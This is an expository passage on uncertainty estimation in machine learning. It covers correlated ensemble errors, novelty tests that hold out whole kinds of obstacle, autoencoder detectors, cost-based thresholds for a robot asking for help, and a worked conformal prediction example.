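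Measuring regret requires many labels for the same input, so the researchers used several datasets that have them, including one with about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. They ranked 14 methods, including deep ensembles and MC dropout, by how well each identified the images with high regret. On CIFAR-10, this ranking was barely correlated with the ranking by detection of unfamiliar images (0.18 and 0.04 for two kinds of unfamiliar data). It closely matched the ranking by how well each method chooses which predictions to withhold (0.96), because most of the error there was reducible. These tests used familiar images, so they do not show which method would detect a shared error on a new kind of object.

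Three studies from 2026 show that agreement among models can be informative and still be unsafe to rely on:

- *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) tested three classifiers under an operating condition missing from their training data. When two of the three agreed, they were wrong 72.9% of the time. When all three agreed, they were still wrong 28.7% of the time.
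- *Wrong Together* (2026) used an ensemble of models to simulate people's answers. Disagreement separated valid from invalid comparisons well, with an AUC of 0.87. But keeping only the 80% of comparisons with the least disagreement reduced the invalid share of the conclusive results only from 63.7% to 54.8%.
- *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images. Whether they answered correctly had an average correlation of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. By its measure, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters.

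The correlation between families suggests that switching architectures removes only part of a shared error. If the errors of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.53, averaging 17 models would leave 56% of the error variance, and averaging any number would leave at least 53%.

### Holding back kinds of novelty

A designer can look for shared errors by removing one kind of obstacle from the training data, testing the networks on images of that obstacle, and counting how often they all agree that the path is clear when it is not. The whole kind has to be removed because holding back random images would leave similar ones in the training set. Repeating the test with other kinds of obstacle, lighting and buildings gives a rough idea of how often the spread is small even though the networks are wrong.

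Such tests cover only the kinds of novelty that the designer already has examples of. If we treat ten held-back kinds as a random sample of all possible kinds, then at 95% confidence, success on all ten shows only that the failure rate on new kinds is at most about a quarter.

A detector that models the inputs, such as an autoencoder, can also help. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar input. In the example with the pillars, a linear autoencoder that compresses each image to one number would reconstruct every training image perfectly but reconstruct the grey pillar with an error of 0.39, even though all the collision predictors agree on it.

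*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes an autoencoder and a bootstrapped ensemble among its detectors. It warns that a powerful autoencoder may also reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, and that ensemble disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty but is not a complete test for anomalies. Such detectors can also raise false alarms. In Rocha and colleagues' experiment, a detector based on distance from the data flagged points whose values the recovered formula gave correctly.

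### Setting the threshold by cost

Paplhám and colleagues argue that how we judge an uncertainty estimate should depend on the decision it is used for. The best score for detecting unfamiliar data compares how common an input is in the new data with how common it is in the training data, so it does not depend on how bad a mistake would be. A robot that can ask a human for help should ask when the expected loss from continuing exceeds the loss from asking. If a crash is 50 times as bad as a request, the robot should ask when the probability of a crash exceeds 0.02.

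When the estimated probabilities are unreliable, the designer can choose the threshold that gives the least total harm from requests and crashes on held-out data. Suppose one threshold leads to 100 requests and three crashes, and a stricter one leads to 250 requests and one crash. If a crash is as bad as 50 requests, the totals are equivalent to 250 and 300 requests, so the looser threshold is better. If a crash is as bad as 200 requests, the totals are 700 and 450, so the stricter one is better. The held-out data should include unfamiliar kinds of input, or the threshold will suit only familiar conditions.

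### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of almost any model into a range or set of answers with a guaranteed coverage rate. Jonkers, Duchateau and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification for 2D/3D Anatomical Landmark Localization Using Multi-Output Conformal Prediction*, describe a version that needs no retraining. For an ensemble that predicts the distance to an obstacle, it could work as follows:

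1. Keep m labelled examples, the calibration set, out of training.
2. For each one, divide the size of the prediction error by the ensemble's standard deviation.
3. Choose an error rate α, and take the k-th largest of these ratios, where k is α(m + 1) rounded down.
4. For a new image, multiply the ensemble's standard deviation by that ratio, and add and subtract the result from the prediction.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 10. If the tenth-largest ratio is 2.4, a prediction of 3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2 becomes a range of 3 ± 0.48 metres. At least 90% of such ranges will contain the true distance. If the networks share a bias on the calibration data, the ratios will be large and the ranges will widen, even if the networks agree.

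The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new ratio is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 10% chance of being among the ten largest. The proof needs no assumption about the model.

A grey pillar breaks this assumption if every pillar in the calibration set is red. Moving the robot to another building also breaks it, and a change in the robot's behaviour may too, since that affects which images it sees. As with the bootstrap, images from one run are not independent examples, so the calibration data should come from many runs.

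Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average over all inputs. If the ranges are right for 95% of common scenes and never right for a rare kind that makes up 5% of all scenes, the overall coverage is still just above 90%. A designer who knows about the rare kind can calibrate on it separately, but there is no calibration data for a kind that nobody has recorded.
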